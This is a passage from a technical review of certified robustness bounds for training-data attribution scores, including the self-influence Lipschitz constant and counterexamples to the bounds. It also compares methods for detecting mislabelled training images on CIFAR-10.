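where φ and φ′ are the features of z and z′. This measures each change relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. In the two-feature example, raising the first entry by 0.01 is now a move of length 0.01, and raising the second by 0.01 is a move of length 1. Both change the score by exactly the length of the move.

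The Lipschitz constant for this distance depends on self-influence, SI(z) = φᵀQ⁻¹φ. Apart from a factor of n and the small λ, this is the formula for leverage with φ in place of the input. Let ψ = Q^(−1/2)φ be the rescaled features, so that SI(z) = ‖ψ‖² and the distance between two points is the ordinary distance between their ψ's. Up to sign and a constant, the sensitivity kernel is then (ψ_testᵀψ)(ψᵢᵀψ). Its slope with respect to ψ is at most 2‖ψ_test‖‖ψᵢ‖‖ψ‖, which gives

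L = 2 · √SI(test) · √SI(i) · R

where R is the largest ‖ψ‖ in the training data. For a given test point, only √SI(i) differs between training samples, so samples with high self-influence have the widest intervals. Doubling φᵢ doubles both the score and L, so these scores are unstable in absolute terms but not necessarily as a proportion of their size.

With the new distance, the constant fell to about 1 million and Li, Li and Chen certified 68.7% of the ranking pairs. They describe the drop as a 76-fold reduction in sensitivity, but the two constants use different units of distance. The perturbations within ε are now much smaller in the directions where the score is most sensitive, although the score still responds the same way to any given change in the data.

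The percentage also depends on ε, and the paper's text doesn't give the ε used for 68.7%. The algorithm caps the test point's self-influence at twice the largest training value, so L is at most 2√2·R³, and an L of 1 million requires R to be at least 71. Covering the replacement of any one of the 50,000 images can then require an ε of up to 2R/n. With an ε that large, each interval would extend above and below the score by at least 40% of the largest score possible for that pair. Few rankings would hold across intervals that wide, so the 68.7% was very probably computed with an ε too small to cover the replacement of an arbitrary image.

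By lowering the self-influence of an unusual test point, the cap also makes that point's intervals narrower than Li, Li and Chen's theorem requires, even though they call the cap conservative.

Two cases show that the intervals can fail even when the features at every data point stay fixed. Suppose 100 training samples and the test point each have the single feature φ = 1, and ignore λ. Then Q = 1, the score is 1 and L = 2, so the interval for ε = 0.1 runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

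- Moving one sample from 1 to 11 costs 10/100 = 0.1. It raises Q to 2.2 and lowers the score to 0.45. The slope bound uses R, the radius of the original data, and this sample has left that radius.
- Moving every sample from 1 to 0.9 also costs 0.1 and stays within the radius. It lowers Q to 0.81 and raises the score to 1.23, because the interval leaves out terms of order ε².

A small correction makes the interval sound for fixed features. If every altered sample stays within R and 2Rε is below 1, the score changes by at most εL/(1 − 2Rε). The bound holds because altering the samples changes the rescaled covariance by at most 2Rε in any direction. In the second case, the corrected limit is 1.25, which covers the actual change of 1.23.

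The proof therefore bounds only how much the score can change when the covariance changes and the two features φ_test and φᵢ stay fixed. It doesn't cover retraining, which would change θ and so the gradients used as features. This limitation applies even to the ResNet-18 test, where only one layer was trained. Abstract Gradient Training does compute interval bounds on θ throughout training, but these certify predictions rather than attribution scores.

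The certificate also does not cover random variation between training runs. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested models for tabular data and found that TRAK's rankings of single training tasks had a stability of 0.78 across random seeds and checkpoints, compared with 0.85 for influence functions.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

Li, Li and Chen also used self-influence to look for wrong labels. They corrupted 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels and ranked all the samples by self-influence. The AUROC, the probability that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one, was 0.970. The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the wrong labels, but someone checking those 10,000 images would also look at about 5,300 with correct labels.

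Li, Li and Chen attribute this result to mislabelled samples lying in sparse regions of feature space, where scores are unstable. But ordinary leverage depends only on the inputs, so it could not detect labels corrupted at random. Self-influence can detect them here because φ contains the prediction error p − e_y, which is large on a wrong label if the model has learned the correct pattern. The plain loss also measures this error, but Li, Li and Chen didn't compare it with self-influence.

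Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, made that comparison with a simpler self-influence score, the length of the gradient, not divided by Q. They fine-tuned whole networks on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, until the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Self-influence had an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.75, and plain loss had 0.74 to 0.76. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its prediction error on that sample is small and both signals weaken. A single layer on fixed features can memorise less, which probably helped in the ResNet-18 test.

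The choice of attribution method also matters. *f-INE* (2025) reports that on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, TRAK found fewer of the wrong labels than influence functions or TracIn did. TracIn sums gradient products over several checkpoints.

Li, Fan and colleagues' own method ignores the gradient's length and uses its pattern, meaning the share that falls on each parameter. A cat labelled "dog" combines the internal activations of a cat with the error signal for "dog", so its pattern fits neither class well. The method relabels each sample as the closest other class and flags it if its pattern then fits better. On the same memorised labels, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. Across 22 image tests, retraining without the flagged samples raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random samples changed it by less than two points.

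The method worked less well on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72, though the other scores computed from the final model alone averaged below 0.6. Plain loss may be enough for anyone who still has an early checkpoint, since its AUROC was 0.98 after two epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong.
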